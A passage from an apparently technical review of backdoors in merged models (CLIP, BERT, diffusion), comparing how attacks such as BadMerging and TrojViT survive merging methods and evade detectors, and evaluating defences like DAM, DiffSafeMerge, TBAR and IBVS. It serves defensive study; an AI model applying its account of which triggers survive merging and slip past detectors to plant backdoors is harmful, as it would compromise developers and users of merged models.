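Merging weakened these backdoors far less than it weakened the older attacks in *BadMerging*. Task arithmetic left an ASR of 92.8% on the two affected tasks, and TIES weakened neither backdoor. One likely reason is the trigger. TrojViT computes the trigger for the model under attack instead of using an arbitrary pattern, so the trigger may partly exploit weaknesses the model already had. In Yang and colleagues' settings, it also covered 3 to 5% of the image, several times the area in *BadMerging*.

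Attacks may have a high ASR under TIES because of how it averages. If only one of six models changes a weight by a large amount, simple averaging leaves a sixth of the change. TIES averages only the entries that remain after trimming and match the elected sign, so it can keep the whole change before scaling by λ. But in *BadMerging*, the older attacks did worse with TIES than with task arithmetic, so TIES does not always preserve backdoors better.

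RegMean and layer-wise AdaMerging had the highest accuracy and the lowest ASR on the affected tasks, so methods that preserve useful skills better don't necessarily preserve backdoors better. With ViT-L/14, layer-wise AdaMerging reduced the ASR to 2.0% on RESISC45, about the same as for a clean model, but left it at 50.8% on EuroSAT. TIES left an average ASR of 94.4% on the two tasks. The three studies did not test TSV or isotropic merging, which keep more of each task's update than the methods in the table.

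The results were also uneven when four of the six source models had backdoors. On ViT-B/32, layer-wise AdaMerging reduced the attack success rate to 19.7% on MNIST and 2.2% on Cars, close to the rates for clean models, but left it at 92.3% on EuroSAT. A merge can therefore remove some backdoors and keep others, and a developer who doesn't know the triggers can't tell which ones remain.

These backdoored checkpoints were easier to notice than the ones in *BadMerging*. The backdoor lowered clean accuracy from 95.3% to 89.0% on RESISC45 and from 99.1% to 94.9% on EuroSAT, so a developer might have rejected both models for their accuracy alone.

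### How much came from the backdoored models

The study's most worrying result is for SVHN, the house-number task. Its source model was clean, yet task arithmetic raised the ASR from 36.2% to 73.1%. Yang and colleagues attribute this to backdoor transfer. They argue that a task vector has a general part, which resembles those of other tasks, and a task-specific part, and that a backdoor in the general part can affect every task in the merge.

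However, a merge of six clean models might also have had a high ASR, and the study reports no such control. Its other experiments partly substitute for one, because they plant backdoors in different source models while keeping the SVHN model clean. The table gives the ASR on SVHN in per cent for three of them.

| Method | Backdoor in DTD | Backdoors in RESISC45 and EuroSAT | Backdoors in MNIST and Cars |
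|---|---|---|---|
| Simple averaging | 72.0 | 73.2 | 89.4 |
| Task arithmetic | 33.1 | 73.1 | 89.2 |
| TIES | 46.0 | 49.6 | 90.3 |
| RegMean | 41.1 | 42.7 | 67.8 |
| AdaMerging, by layer | 38.3 | 38.2 | 53.1 |

For every method except task arithmetic, the ASR on SVHN was nearly the same whether the backdoor was in one model trained on textures or in two trained on overhead images (the first two columns). This suggests that most of the rise to 73% came from merging itself. Averaging reduces the clean SVHN vector to a sixth of its size, which leaves a weaker classifier whose output a trigger can change more easily.

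The exception supports this interpretation. Task arithmetic reached 78.1% accuracy on SVHN in the first experiment and 67.8% in the second, so the first merge probably used a larger λ. With more of the clean SVHN vector in the merge, the attack success rate fell below that of the separate clean model.

The third column is better evidence of transfer, because MNIST and SVHN are both digit tasks. When the MNIST model had a backdoor, the ASR on SVHN was 15 to 41 points higher than in the second experiment. The Cars model also had a backdoor in that test, but it is a much less likely cause. Backdoors therefore seem to spread between related tasks, but the evidence that they spread between unrelated ones is weak.

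The same comparison also shows how much of the attack success rate (ASR) attributed to succession comes from the source model's own backdoor. When the SVHN and DTD models had backdoors and the RESISC45 and EuroSAT models were clean, simple averaging gave an ASR of 18.6% on RESISC45 and 83.5% on EuroSAT. Using backdoored models for these two tasks raised the figures to 86.2% and 100%. The RESISC45 backdoor clearly survived the merge, but most of the ASR on EuroSAT was present even with a clean EuroSAT model. With RegMean, the ASR on EuroSAT rose from 32.2% with a clean EuroSAT model to 97.0% with a backdoored one, so most of it came from the source model's backdoor.

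### Measuring the attack success rate

An ASR means little without a suitable baseline. In *BadMerging*, clean merges scored below 0.5%, so almost any success comes from the attack. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, separate clean models scored between 2.4% and 42.1%, depending on the task. Layer-wise AdaMerging left an ASR of 54.9% on RESISC45, which is only 13 points above the clean fine-tuned model but 42 points above the 13.0% of the merge with a clean RESISC45 model. The clean merge is the better baseline, because merging can raise or lower the ASR even without a backdoor. For an inherent trigger, even a clean model may have a high ASR. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, the trigger succeeded on 79.3% of the clean car model's images before merging.

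Averaging ASR over all tasks can reverse the ranking of the methods. TIES preserved the two planted backdoors almost completely, but its six-task ASR was lower than that of simple averaging (47.4% against 53.8%) because it had lower ASR on the clean tasks. Similarly, the 53.6% average for task arithmetic could suggest that triggers work about half the time, but on EuroSAT they always worked. Developers need to see the ASR for each affected task separately, together with that task's baseline.

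Studies also differ in which test images they count. Hsu and colleagues calculate ASR as the share of all test images classified as the target class, including images that belong to that class. A perfect classifier that ignored the trigger would therefore have an ASR of 10% on a balanced task with ten classes, and 1% on one with 100 classes. The earlier definition leaves out images of the target class, so it would give zero in both cases.

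Papers differ even in what they count as a successful attack on other tasks. Yang and colleagues count a triggered SVHN image only if the merged model assigns it to the target class. Zhu and colleagues count every image from a non-target task whose predicted class changes when they add the trigger, whatever the new class is. Suppose a trigger hides part of the picture and changes 300 of 1,000 predictions, but only 20 of them to the target class. The success rate is 2% under the first definition and 30% under the second, which would include images whose predictions any sticker of the same size might have changed.

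## Checking source models and merging them defensively

A developer who doesn't know an attacker's trigger can't measure its attack success rate (ASR). The rates in the previous section come from researchers who planted the backdoors themselves. Zhu and colleagues note that few defences exist for merging, and that a defender doesn't know which task vectors are malicious, if any. Before merging, the developer can only look for indirect signs of a backdoor in each source model, or choose a merging method that weakens backdoors in general.

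### What a developer can check

The easiest things to check are who trained the checkpoint, from which base model and on what data. A trustworthy contributor makes a deliberate attack less likely but doesn't rule out a backdoor. *Here's a Free Lunch* (Arora, He and colleagues, 2024) points out that people can publish a backdoored model by accident if they train it on a public dataset that someone else has poisoned.

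The developer can also test the checkpoint's clean accuracy. This would catch some careless attacks, such as the TrojViT backdoors that lowered the accuracy of the two overhead-image models by 4 to 6 points, but not a careful one. Zhang and colleagues, who designed the BadMerging attack, assume that the attacker advertises the most accurate model available for its task, so choosing the checkpoint with the best score offers no protection. Testing the merged model's clean accuracy doesn't help either, since their backdoors changed it by at most 0.2 points with any of five merging methods.

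Hsu and colleagues warn that users will have difficulty verifying a task vector from its values alone, because several providers may offer different vectors for the same task.

### Backdoor detectors

Standard detectors check whether one class is unusually easy to trigger. For each class, Neural Cleanse computes a small pattern that makes the model predict that class. The target class of a backdoor should need a much smaller pattern than the others, and an anomaly index above 2 marks the model as backdoored. MM-BD measures how far an optimised input can push each class's score above all the other scores. It flags a model if this gap is unusually large for one class, with a p-value below 0.05.

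Zhang and colleagues ran both detectors on the attacker's source models and on the merged models. The table compares models without a backdoor to models that carry an on-task or off-task BadMerging backdoor.

| Model tested | Attacker's task | Index, clean | Index, on-task | Index, off-task | p-value, clean | p-value, on-task | p-value, off-task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | CIFAR-100 | 1.16 | 1.01 | 1.51 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
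| Source | ImageNet, 100 classes | 0.89 | 1.57 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| Merged | CIFAR-100 | 0.89 | 1.31 | 0.89 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| Merged | ImageNet, 100 classes | 1.48 | 0.94 | 1.78 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.42 |

Neither detector flagged any of the eight backdoored models. Stricter thresholds would not have helped, because clean and backdoored models had overlapping values. For example, the merged ImageNet model had a higher anomaly index without a backdoor (1.48) than with the on-task backdoor (0.94). The detectors may have missed the backdoors because BadMerging starts from weaknesses in the base model. If the base model has such a weakness for every class, the target class may not stand out.

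Hsu and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse, MM-BD and activation clustering, which checks whether the images of one class form separate groups inside the network. All three missed the malicious task vectors, both alone and combined with a clean vector. They also missed ordinary backdoors in CLIP, so the failure isn't specific to attacks designed for task arithmetic. The researchers suggest that the detectors fail because they are designed for ordinary classifiers with a fixed set of outputs, whereas CLIP compares images with text. This may not be the whole explanation, because CLIP also produces one score per class once the user has supplied the class names.

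A defender can also filter out suspicious images while the merged model is in use. Scale-up changes each image and checks how the model's predictions change, since they tend to change differently when the image contains a trigger. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, with a threshold that wrongly rejected 10% of clean images, it missed between 27% and 61% of the triggered ones. The average was about 43%, so an attacker who can try more than once would soon get through.

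Fine-pruning, which removes units that matter little for ordinary images, did even worse. Zhang and colleagues assumed the defender knew which source model had the backdoor. Even so, when pruning had cut that model's accuracy to below 50%, the ASR had fallen by only about 0.5% for CIFAR-100 and 1% for ImageNet.

*From Purity to Peril* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed that source models can each pass inspection and still produce a backdoored model when merged, so developers need to test the merged model too.

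### Averaging with clean models for the same task

A developer can weaken a backdoor without finding it by averaging the suspect model with other models for the same task. Averaging keeps the skill that all the models share and dilutes what only one has learned, as with the shortcuts in *Fuse to Forget*.

Arora and colleagues tested this on language models. They fine-tuned BERT to classify film reviews and made five backdoored versions, each with a different kind of trigger. They averaged each version with one clean model, and then averaged all six models together. The table gives the ASR in per cent.

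| Trigger | Backdoored model | Averaged with one clean model | All six models averaged | Clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100 | 59.3 | 12.7 | 8.6 |
| An added sentence | 100 | 34.7 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| A particular sentence structure | 95.7 | 38.5 | 19.2 | 16.8 |
| Replacement by synonyms | 97.9 | 66.1 | 32.0 | 21.5 |
| Words typical of one label | 81.5 | 58.0 | 47.5 | 41.4 |

One clean model wasn't enough, but averaging six models brought the attack success rate (ASR) close to the clean model's for most triggers and kept clean accuracy at about 93%. On four datasets, averaging six models reduced the mean ASR from about 95% to 26%, compared with 20% for a clean model.

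The other models don't have to be clean. Averaging only the five backdoored models gave almost the same results, because each trigger was present in just one of them. Averaging would not protect a developer against an attacker who uploads several checkpoints with the same trigger. Similar backdoors can also reinforce each other, as Pawlak and colleagues found with CLIP.

The choice of models matters more when their training data differ. Arora and colleagues averaged the model that had the rare-word trigger with a clean model trained on another collection of reviews. The ASR stayed at 99.5% with a model trained on IMDB film reviews and fell to 78.0% with one trained on Amazon product reviews. Averaging the triggered model with three clean models, for IMDB, Amazon and Yelp, reduced the ASR to 13.1%.

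The defence also weakens if the backdoored model is trained for longer than the others. When Arora and colleagues averaged a backdoored model trained for nine passes through the data with a clean model trained for three, the ASR was 67.3%. Longer training probably moves the weights further, so the backdoored model contributes a larger change to the average. In averages of six models with mixed training lengths, the ASR stayed close to that of a clean model.

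An attacker who prepares for averaging is a more serious problem, because the BadMerging attack can survive even in averages of CLIP models for the same task.

This defence also requires several models with the same architecture for the same task. Developers often merge models because they have only one for each task. If they had one they knew to be clean, they could use it instead of the suspect model. Averaging is therefore most useful when a developer has several checkpoints for a task and can't tell which to trust.

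Clean task vectors for other tasks are a poor substitute. Hsu and colleagues added three and then seven of them to a malicious vector for traffic signs, and the attack remained effective at λ = 0.3. At λ = 0.8, adding more clean vectors reduced the ASR, but also reduced clean accuracy so much that the merged model was of little use. Lowering λ below 0.3 also reduced clean accuracy.

### Defense-Aware Merging

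Defense-Aware Merging (DAM) is designed to find the weights that carry a backdoor and leave them out of the merge. It can be used without knowing the trigger or which source models are malicious, but it does need unlabelled images from every task. Yang and colleagues use the unlabelled test images, as the original AdaMerging does.

DAM learns two masks, M₁ and M₂, each with one number for every weight. The merged model is

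θ_merged = θ_pre + Σᵢ λᵢ (M₁ ⊙ M₂ ⊙ τᵢ),

where ⊙ again means entry-by-entry multiplication. If either mask is 1 at some weight, it leaves the changes to that weight alone. If it is 0, the weight returns to its value in the base model. M₁ is meant to reduce interference between tasks, and M₂ to remove backdoors. Training repeats four steps:

1. Find the merging coefficients λᵢ that give the most confident predictions on clean images, as AdaMerging does.
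2. For each task, compute a single perturbation, a pattern to add to all of that task's images. This stands in for the unknown trigger.
3. Adjust M₁ to improve the merged model's predictions on clean images.
4. Adjust M₂, together with M₁, to improve its predictions on images with the perturbation.

The substitution in step 2 relies on earlier findings that adversarial perturbations of a backdoored model produce features similar to those the real trigger produces. Yang and colleagues also assume that the weights behind a backdoor are especially sensitive to such a perturbation, and M₂ is meant to locate them by that sensitivity.

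The method seems to have two weaknesses. The masks apply to all the task vectors at once, so resetting a suspect weight also discards the clean models' changes to it. Training also has no labels, so it uses the entropy of predictions to measure their quality. A backdoored model can assign a very high probability to the target class for a triggered image, so low entropy on perturbed images doesn't show that the backdoor has gone.

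Yang and colleagues tested DAM on the merges of six CLIP ViT-B/32 models described earlier, in which two or four of the models had TrojViT backdoors. The best comparable method is Concrete merging with layer-wise coefficients, which learns a mask against interference but not one against backdoors. The table gives percentages, and "Affected tasks" are those whose source models had backdoors.

| Backdoored models | Method | Accuracy, six tasks | ASR, RESISC45 | ASR, EuroSAT | ASR, affected tasks | ASR, six tasks |
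|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Concrete | 85.9 | 46.0 | 95.7 | 70.8 | 37.7 |
| 2 | DAM | 85.2 | 43.4 | 85.6 | 64.5 | 35.8 |
| 4 | Concrete | 86.6 | 61.3 | 89.1 | 44.5 | 44.8 |
| 4 | DAM | 85.9 | 32.3 | 82.6 | 34.0 | 36.1 |

With two backdoored models, DAM lowered the ASR on the affected tasks by about 6 points and accuracy by 0.7 points. Separate clean models have an ASR of 33.2% on these two tasks, so DAM removed only about a sixth of the excess over clean models. Fisher merging, an older method that weights each model's parameters by their estimated importance, had a lower ASR on these tasks (59.6%), but its accuracy was only 76.3%.

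Much of the backdoor's effect on RESISC45 seems to have survived DAM. The ASR of 43.4% is close to the 42.1% of a separate clean model, but layer-wise AdaMerging had an ASR of only 13.0% on this task when the RESISC45 source model was clean. DAM also did nothing to stop backdoors from spreading to SVHN, where the ASR was 47.1%, compared with 44.7% for Concrete merging and 36.2% for the clean source model.

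The reduction was larger with four backdoored models, where the average ASR on the affected tasks fell from 44.5% to 34.0%, but results varied widely by task. On MNIST and Cars, DAM's rates of 18.5% and 2.4% were no higher than those of separate clean models, though layer-wise AdaMerging achieved nearly the same rates without a defence. DAM's clearest success was on RESISC45, where its ASR was 32.3%, compared with 61.3% for Concrete merging and 52.3% for AdaMerging. On EuroSAT, the trigger still worked 82.6% of the time with DAM.

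Yang and colleagues describe the backdoors as mitigated. This is fair for RESISC45 in the four-backdoor test but misleading for EuroSAT, where the trigger still works on more than four images in five. "Slightly weakened" would describe the two-backdoor result better.

Tests with one mask at a time suggest that M₂ does little against backdoors by itself. With two backdoored models, learning only the coefficients gave a six-task ASR of 37.1% and an accuracy of 85.5%. Adding only M₂ left the ASR at 37.0% and lowered accuracy to 80.3%. Only the two masks together reduced the ASR, to 35.8%. With four backdoored models, both masks together lowered the ASR from 40.7% to 36.1%, but M₁ alone raised it to 44.8%, so a mask that only reduces interference can help preserve backdoors.

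Yang and colleagues also compared DAM with averaging, adding a clean model for each task that had a backdoored one. The figures are percentages, and the ASR appears to be averaged over all six tasks.

| Source models | Averaging: accuracy | Averaging: ASR | DAM: accuracy | DAM: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 backdoored and 6 clean | 83.8 | 29.5 | 85.8 | 24.5 |
| 4 backdoored and 6 clean | 81.1 | 33.6 | 86.8 | 27.1 |

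DAM did better than averaging in both settings, but the extra clean models helped more than DAM did. Averaging with them gave an ASR of 29.5%, compared with 35.8% for DAM without them. Adding two clean models to DAM lowered its ASR by 11 points, while replacing Concrete merging with DAM lowered ASR by only 2. A developer who can find a second checkpoint for each task should probably include it, whichever merging method they use.

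A final test added the BadMerging attack to merges that already contained TrojViT backdoors. The average ASR rose only from 35.8% to 36.4% with two backdoored models, and from 36.1% to 37.1% with four. Yang and colleagues conclude that DAM defends against BadMerging, but the evidence is weak because the average was already high and covers six tasks. The same rise could come from a new backdoor that raised the ASR on a single task by about 3.5 points in the first case or about 6 points in the second, or from larger changes that partly cancelled out. Separate results for the new trigger would be more informative.

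### Backdoors in merged image generators

DAM depends on class predictions, so it can't protect models that generate images. *DiffSafeMerge* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture by repeatedly predicting and removing some of the noise. The models were unconditional, meaning that they take no text prompt. A backdoored model produces ordinary pictures from ordinary noise, but if the noise contains the trigger, it produces the attacker's chosen picture. The ASR is the share of triggered outputs that closely match this picture.

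The experiments used pairs of models merged with equal weights. Some pairs had one clean and one backdoored model, and others had two backdoored models with different target pictures, a hat and a cat. The pairs covered four attacks and two datasets, CIFAR-10 and the face photograph collection CelebA-HQ.

Plain averaging removed most of the backdoors. In 10 of the 14 pairs, no triggered output matched a target picture. Three of the four exceptions came from a version of BadMerging and had attack success rates of 48% to 100%. The fourth had a rate of 0.2%. When both models had backdoors, the merged model inherited the hat backdoor but not the cat backdoor.

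The two strongest cases would have been easy to notice. Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures how much a set of generated images differs from real ones, so lower is better. Plain merges for CIFAR-10 had an FID of about 430 with BadMerging and below 50 with the other attacks, so anyone who looked at the ordinary output would probably have rejected the BadMerging models. The third case, on faces, had an FID of 140, within the range of the other merges.

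DiffSafeMerge is designed for an automated service that can't inspect every model by hand or reject one merely on suspicion. The service has its own trusted copy of the base model and a few clean images, eight for CIFAR-10 and four for CelebA-HQ. The defence divides the network into groups of layers, called blocks, and tests each source model's contribution to each block:

1. Run the merged network with and without the contribution, on clean images with ordinary noise and on the same images with altered noise. The alterations include patches and textures but use no knowledge of the real trigger.
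2. Repeat this for several merging ratios and several stages of noise removal.
3. Give the contribution a high risk score if the altered noise greatly increases its effect, and the effect points in a similar direction at different merging ratios. Lower the score if removing the contribution makes the network worse at removing noise from clean images.
4. Shrink the risky contributions towards the base model.

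If α is a model's intended weight in the merge and a is the risk score of its contribution to a block, the new weight is

c = α(1 − ηa),

where η sets the strength of the defence. With α = 0.5, a = 0.8 and η = 1, the weight falls to 0.1. The other source model's weight doesn't rise to compensate, because that model may be malicious too. The algorithm tries five values of η from 0 to 1 and keeps the largest one that raises the error on clean images by no more than 2%.

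With DiffSafeMerge, no triggered output matched a target picture in any of the 14 pairs. Each test used 3,072 outputs for CIFAR-10 or 768 for CelebA-HQ, so the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the attack success rate is about 0.13% for CIFAR-10 and 0.5% for CelebA-HQ. The average FID was 49.7 for CIFAR-10 and 164.1 for CelebA-HQ. Pruning suspicious units from the merged model also reduced the attack success rate to zero but damaged image quality much more, with FIDs of 243 and 418. DiffSafeMerge still left some of the face models with poor image quality, including one with an FID of 340, compared with 248 after plain merging.

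The 14 pairs provide limited evidence for the defence. Plain merging had already removed the backdoor in ten of them. Of the other four, Zhang and colleagues had used two, the BadMerging pairs for CIFAR-10, to tune the method, and the backdoor in a third rarely worked. The 48% case on faces is the only remaining strong backdoor on which they had not tuned the defence.

The risk scores may also be unnecessary. On one of the tuning pairs, shrinking all the contributions by the same factor reduced the ASR to zero with an FID of 51.7, slightly better than DiffSafeMerge's 57.1. Choosing blocks at random also removed the backdoor, though image quality varied. The scoring was also sensitive to its settings, since using 16 clean images instead of eight brought the ASR back to 100%.

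Using the base model alone also worked, with an FID of 52.4. When both source models were clean, FID was 50.9 for the base model, 50.4 for plain merging and 51.2 for DiffSafeMerge. The source models therefore added almost nothing that FID could measure, so a defence could discard most of what they had learned without noticeably worsening the score. Testing whether DiffSafeMerge preserves useful skills would require source models that can each generate something the base model can't.

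## Removing a backdoor by adding or subtracting weights

Defense-Aware Merging and DiffSafeMerge change how the merge works. A developer who already has a merged model can instead try to repair it by editing its weights again. Subtracting a task vector can suppress an ordinary skill, so subtracting the right vector might also suppress a backdoor.

The ideal vector to subtract is the attacker's backdoor vector, which is the difference between the backdoored model and a clean model for the same task, θ_clean. A merge contains λ times this vector, so subtracting that amount would give the same merged model that an honest contributor's checkpoint would have produced. But the attacker never publishes θ_clean, and a developer who had it would merge it instead. Any practical repair therefore needs a substitute for the backdoor vector. The developer should compute this substitute rather than download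 it, because Hsu and colleagues showed that a stranger's vector can carry a backdoor that works even when the vector is subtracted.

### TBAR: strengthening the backdoor to find it

Abdelraheem and colleagues estimate the backdoor vector by first making the backdoor stronger. Their method, TBAR (trigger removal by backdoor arithmetic), has four steps:

1. Collect a small set of images that contain the trigger, and label them all with the attacker's target class.
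2. Fine-tune the suspect model θ_b on these images, which gives the weights θ_b+t.
3. Compute the change, τ_t = θ_b+t − θ_b.
4. Subtract it from the suspect model: θ_repaired = θ_b − λτ_t, with λ chosen on held-out images.

TBAR closely resembles the method Ilharco and colleagues used to reduce GPT-2's toxicity, but it starts its extra training from the suspect model instead of the base model.

The main experiments used unmerged CLIP ViT-B/32 models that had learned a backdoor during fine-tuning. Each model was fine-tuned on one dataset in which 3% of the images were poisoned. The triggers were a small patch of noise (BadNet), faint noise over the whole image (Blended) and a slight warping of the image (WaNet). The real trigger was known, and TBAR used 2,000 images containing it. The table gives percentages averaged over four runs. The last column, calculated from the others, is the share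 of the accuracy gain from fine-tuning that remained after the repair.

| Dataset | Trigger | Accuracy, base model | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after | ASR, before | ASR, after | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN397 | BadNet | 61.5 | 74.4 | 70.7 | 91.4 | 1.3 | 71 |
| SUN397 | Blended | 61.5 | 74.7 | 73.4 | 99.9 | 0.0 | 90 |
| SUN397 | WaNet | 61.5 | 74.7 | 73.3 | 99.6 | 0.0 | 89 |
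| CIFAR-100 | BadNet | 62.5 | 88.8 | 85.6 | 100 | 0.0 | 88 |
| CIFAR-100 | Blended | 62.5 | 88.7 | 85.2 | 100 | 0.2 | 87 |
| CIFAR-100 | WaNet | 62.5 | 88.7 | 87.6 | 99.7 | 0.0 | 96 |
| ImageNet | BadNet | 59.6 | 67.2 | 63.9 | 93.6 | 2.0 | 56 |
| ImageNet | Blended | 59.6 | 67.5 | 66.1 | 99.9 | 0.0 | 82 |
| ImageNet | WaNet | 59.6 | 67.6 | 65.8 | 99.9 | 0.0 | 77 |

TBAR nearly always removed the backdoor. Abdelraheem and colleagues summarise the loss as about 4% of clean accuracy, but the base model already had most of that accuracy, so the loss is a larger share of what fine-tuning added. On ImageNet with the BadNet trigger, TBAR removed almost half of that gain.

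In a test with WaNet, changing λ by 10% in either direction hardly affected the ASR or clean accuracy. Mixing clean images into the set had a larger effect. It worsened the balance between accuracy and ASR, presumably because the resulting vector then also encoded part of the ordinary task.

### Does the backdoor have its own direction?

TBAR relies on weight disentanglement, here between clean images and triggered ones. Abdelraheem and colleagues tested for it by splitting the model's total change from the base weights into two parts. The trigger part was λτ_t, with λ just large enough to bring the ASR to zero, and the clean part was the rest. They measured the disentanglement error ξ between the two parts and found a large region where it was low.

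At full strength, the error on clean images repeats the earlier result. It compares the repaired model (the base model plus the clean part) with the suspect model (the base model plus both parts), so a low error only means that the repair changed few predictions on clean images. The error on triggered images is more informative because it compares the suspect model with the base model plus the trigger part alone. A low error there means that the trigger part can produce the backdoor behaviour without the clean part.

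Abdelraheem and colleagues got stronger evidence from a transfer test. They computed trigger vectors on a backdoored ImageNet model and subtracted them from backdoored models for CIFAR-100 and SUN397. The CIFAR-100 model had the same trigger and target class as the ImageNet model, and its ASR fell from almost 100% to at most 0.5% for all three triggers. The SUN397 model had the same trigger but a different target class, "river" instead of "orange". Its ASR still fell to 1.0% for BadNet, 1.7% for WaNet and 5.1% for Blended. The vectors seem to encode a response to the trigger more than a link to one class.

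On SUN397, however, the repair for the Blended attack also removed nearly all the accuracy the model had gained from fine-tuning. Clean accuracy fell from 74.8% to 62.9%, barely above the base model's 61.5%.

### When the trigger is unknown

A developer who suspects a backdoor rarely has examples of its trigger. For this case, Abdelraheem and colleagues combine TBAR with DECREE, an existing detector that searches for the smallest pattern that gives all images similar embeddings. This pattern is usually larger for a clean encoder than for a backdoored one. In the clean ViT-B/32, the pattern was 14.7% of the maximum possible size, compared with 2.1% for a model with the BadNet backdoor, 4.5% for Blended and 9.2% for WaNet.

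The developer adds the recovered pattern to clean images, sees which class the suspect model predicts, and uses these images and that class in place of the real triggered images and target class. The true ASR often keeps falling after the recovered pattern has stopped working, so the search for λ continues for about ten more steps unless clean accuracy falls below a limit (90% of its original value for ViT-B/32).

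These experiments used a harder setting, in which the attacker fine-tuned both of CLIP's encoders on 500,000 captioned images, 1,500 of them poisoned. The two new triggers are SIG, a faint pattern of waves, and BadCLIP, a patch optimised against CLIP. The table gives ImageNet accuracy and ASR as percentages.

| Model | Trigger | Before: accuracy | Before: ASR | Known trigger: accuracy | Known trigger: ASR | Unknown trigger: accuracy | Unknown trigger: ASR |
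|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | BadNet | 61.7 | 84.5 | 59.3 | 0.4 | 60.3 | 0.3 |
| ViT-B/32 | Blended | 61.4 | 99.7 | 60.5 | 0.1 | 55.6 | 0.9 |
| ViT-B/32 | WaNet | 61.3 | 93.1 | 60.1 | 0.1 | 56.9 | 0.6 |
| ViT-B/32 | SIG | 61.4 | 99.0 | 59.0 | 0.4 | 55.4 | 5.4 |
| ViT-L/14 | BadNet | 74.9 | 99.9 | 74.2 | 0.1 | 74.3 | 15.3 |
| ViT-L/14 | Blended | 74.8 | 99.9 | 74.3 | 0.2 | 73.7 | 1.2 |
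| ViT-L/14 | WaNet | 74.8 | 99.8 | 74.1 | 0.2 | 74.4 | 0.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | BadCLIP | 74.8 | 100 | 72.7 | 0.1 | – | – |

With an unknown trigger, TBAR still removed most of the backdoors, though for Blended and SIG on ViT-B/32 it lowered accuracy by almost the maximum allowed. Fine-tuning on 100,000 clean captioned images lowered accuracy more. CleanCLIP, which uses this approach, reduced the BadNet ASR on ViT-B/32 to 4.1% but lowered ImageNet accuracy to 51.4%. It also lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100, which wasn't part of the training, from 63.8% to 48.4%, while TBAR with the known trigger left it at 63.9%.

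DECREE fails to detect BadCLIP, so TBAR has no recovered pattern to use against that attack. For SIG, the recovered pattern made the suspect model predict "television", but it did the same to clean CLIP, so the search had found a weakness of the base model rather than the attacker's target, "banana". Abdelraheem and colleagues identified the right class only by checking which class's scores differed most between the suspect and clean models. BadMerging triggers also exploit weaknesses of the base model, so the search could easily fail in the same way on a merged model.

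A low ASR also doesn't prove that the trigger is harmless. *Don't Shift the Trigger* examined gradient ascent, which trains a model not to predict the target label on triggered images. It found that the trigger's effect can move to other classes, so the ASR falls while the trigger still causes errors. Subtracting a vector is a more restrained edit than gradient ascent. In Abdelraheem and colleagues' tests, gradient ascent matched TBAR after one or two passes through the triggered images, then often destroyed clean accuracy. But they report only clean accuracy and ASR, which would not reveal a shifted trigger with either method.

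Only one small experiment applied TBAR to merged models. The merges combined a CIFAR-100 model containing a BadMerging backdoor with clean models for other tasks. After the repair, the ASR was 0.14% for task arithmetic and 0.05% for TIES, and clean accuracy fell by about half a percentage point for both. The repair appears to have used the attacker's real trigger, so the experiment shows that the backdoor can be removed from a merged model, but not that a developer could remove it without the trigger.

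### Subtracting a different backdoor

Injection BV Subtraction (IBVS), from Pawlak and colleagues, avoids the search for the trigger. The developer invents a simple trigger, such as a white square, and fine-tunes two models on any convenient dataset, one with this trigger and one without. The difference between them is a backdoor vector, V_b − V_c, and the developer subtracts it from the merged model:

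θ_repaired = θ_merged − λ(V_b − V_c).

This can help only if the white square's vector resembles the unknown attacker's. Pawlak and colleagues found a cosine similarity of 0.50 to 0.67 between the vectors of BadNets and BadMerging attacks on the same dataset. They also found that adding a BadNets vector to a model made a BadMerging trigger more effective, but adding a BadMerging vector did not do the same for a BadNets trigger. Subtracting a BadNets vector should therefore make a BadMerging trigger less effective.

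The similarity means less if the two vectors share the same clean model, c. The differences b₁ − c and b₂ − c have a cosine similarity of about 0.5 even when b₁, b₂ and c are unrelated and of equal length, because both contain −c. Even if a similarity of 0.6 were real, subtracting the best possible multiple of the substitute would leave √(1 − 0.6²) = 80% of the length of the attacker's vector.

Pawlak and colleagues tested the defence on the same-task averages described earlier, with nine clean models and one BadMerging model. The table gives percentages for ViT-B/32. The rows up to λ = 0.3 use the white square.

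| λ | CIFAR-100: accuracy | CIFAR-100: ASR | ImageNet, 100 classes: accuracy | ImageNet, 100 classes: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no defence) | 89.7 | 27.3 | 85.9 | 84.0 |
| 0.1 | 89.8 | 25.6 | 85.9 | 78.8 |
| 0.3 | 89.6 | 20.7 | 85.5 | 66.8 |
| 0.5 | 89.1 | 11.1 | 85.2 | 50.7 |

The defence reduces accuracy only slightly here, but the backdoor still works half the time on the ImageNet classes. Against a stronger attack, which combines four backdoor vectors into one, λ = 0.5 lowered the ASR from 92.0% to 64.9% on CIFAR-100 but only from 99.9% to 99.1% on ImageNet. Pawlak and colleagues describe IBVS as a simple baseline for further work, not a final solution.

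They report no test of the defence on merges of models for different tasks, where BadMerging succeeded 99.9% of the time. Zhu and colleagues tested this in 2026 by merging six ViT-B/32 models for CIFAR-100, cars, indoor and outdoor scenes, satellite images, traffic signs and pets. The attacker contributed the CIFAR-100 model and targeted the cars task. IBVS lowered the ASR on cars from 98.4% to 64.2%, but it also lowered average accuracy from 63.6% to 42.9%.

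The two sets of results differ mainly in accuracy. The ASR fell by 34 points in the retest and by 33 points in the original ImageNet test at λ = 0.5. Accuracy fell by 20.8 points in the retest and by 0.7 points in the original test.

The most likely reason is the size of the edit. Zhu and colleagues tuned λ to balance accuracy and ASR and used 2.0, four times the largest value in the original tests. Even that earlier maximum, 0.5, is far more than is needed to cancel the backdoor. An average of ten models contains only a tenth of the attacker's backdoor vector. If a substitute vector has a similar length to the attacker's and a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it, the best multiple to subtract is therefore 0.06. At λ = 0.5 or 2.0, most of the subtraction pushes the model away from triggers in general, and the unrelated parts of the vector do more damage as λ increases.

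The merge of six tasks was also more fragile. In the original tests, all ten models had learned the same task, so their average kept that skill at full strength, but in the retest each skill came mostly from one scaled-down task vector. Afterwards the model scored 44.8% on cars, 56.4% on SUN397, 22.5% on satellite images and 16.7% on traffic signs, 7 to 23 points below plain CLIP.

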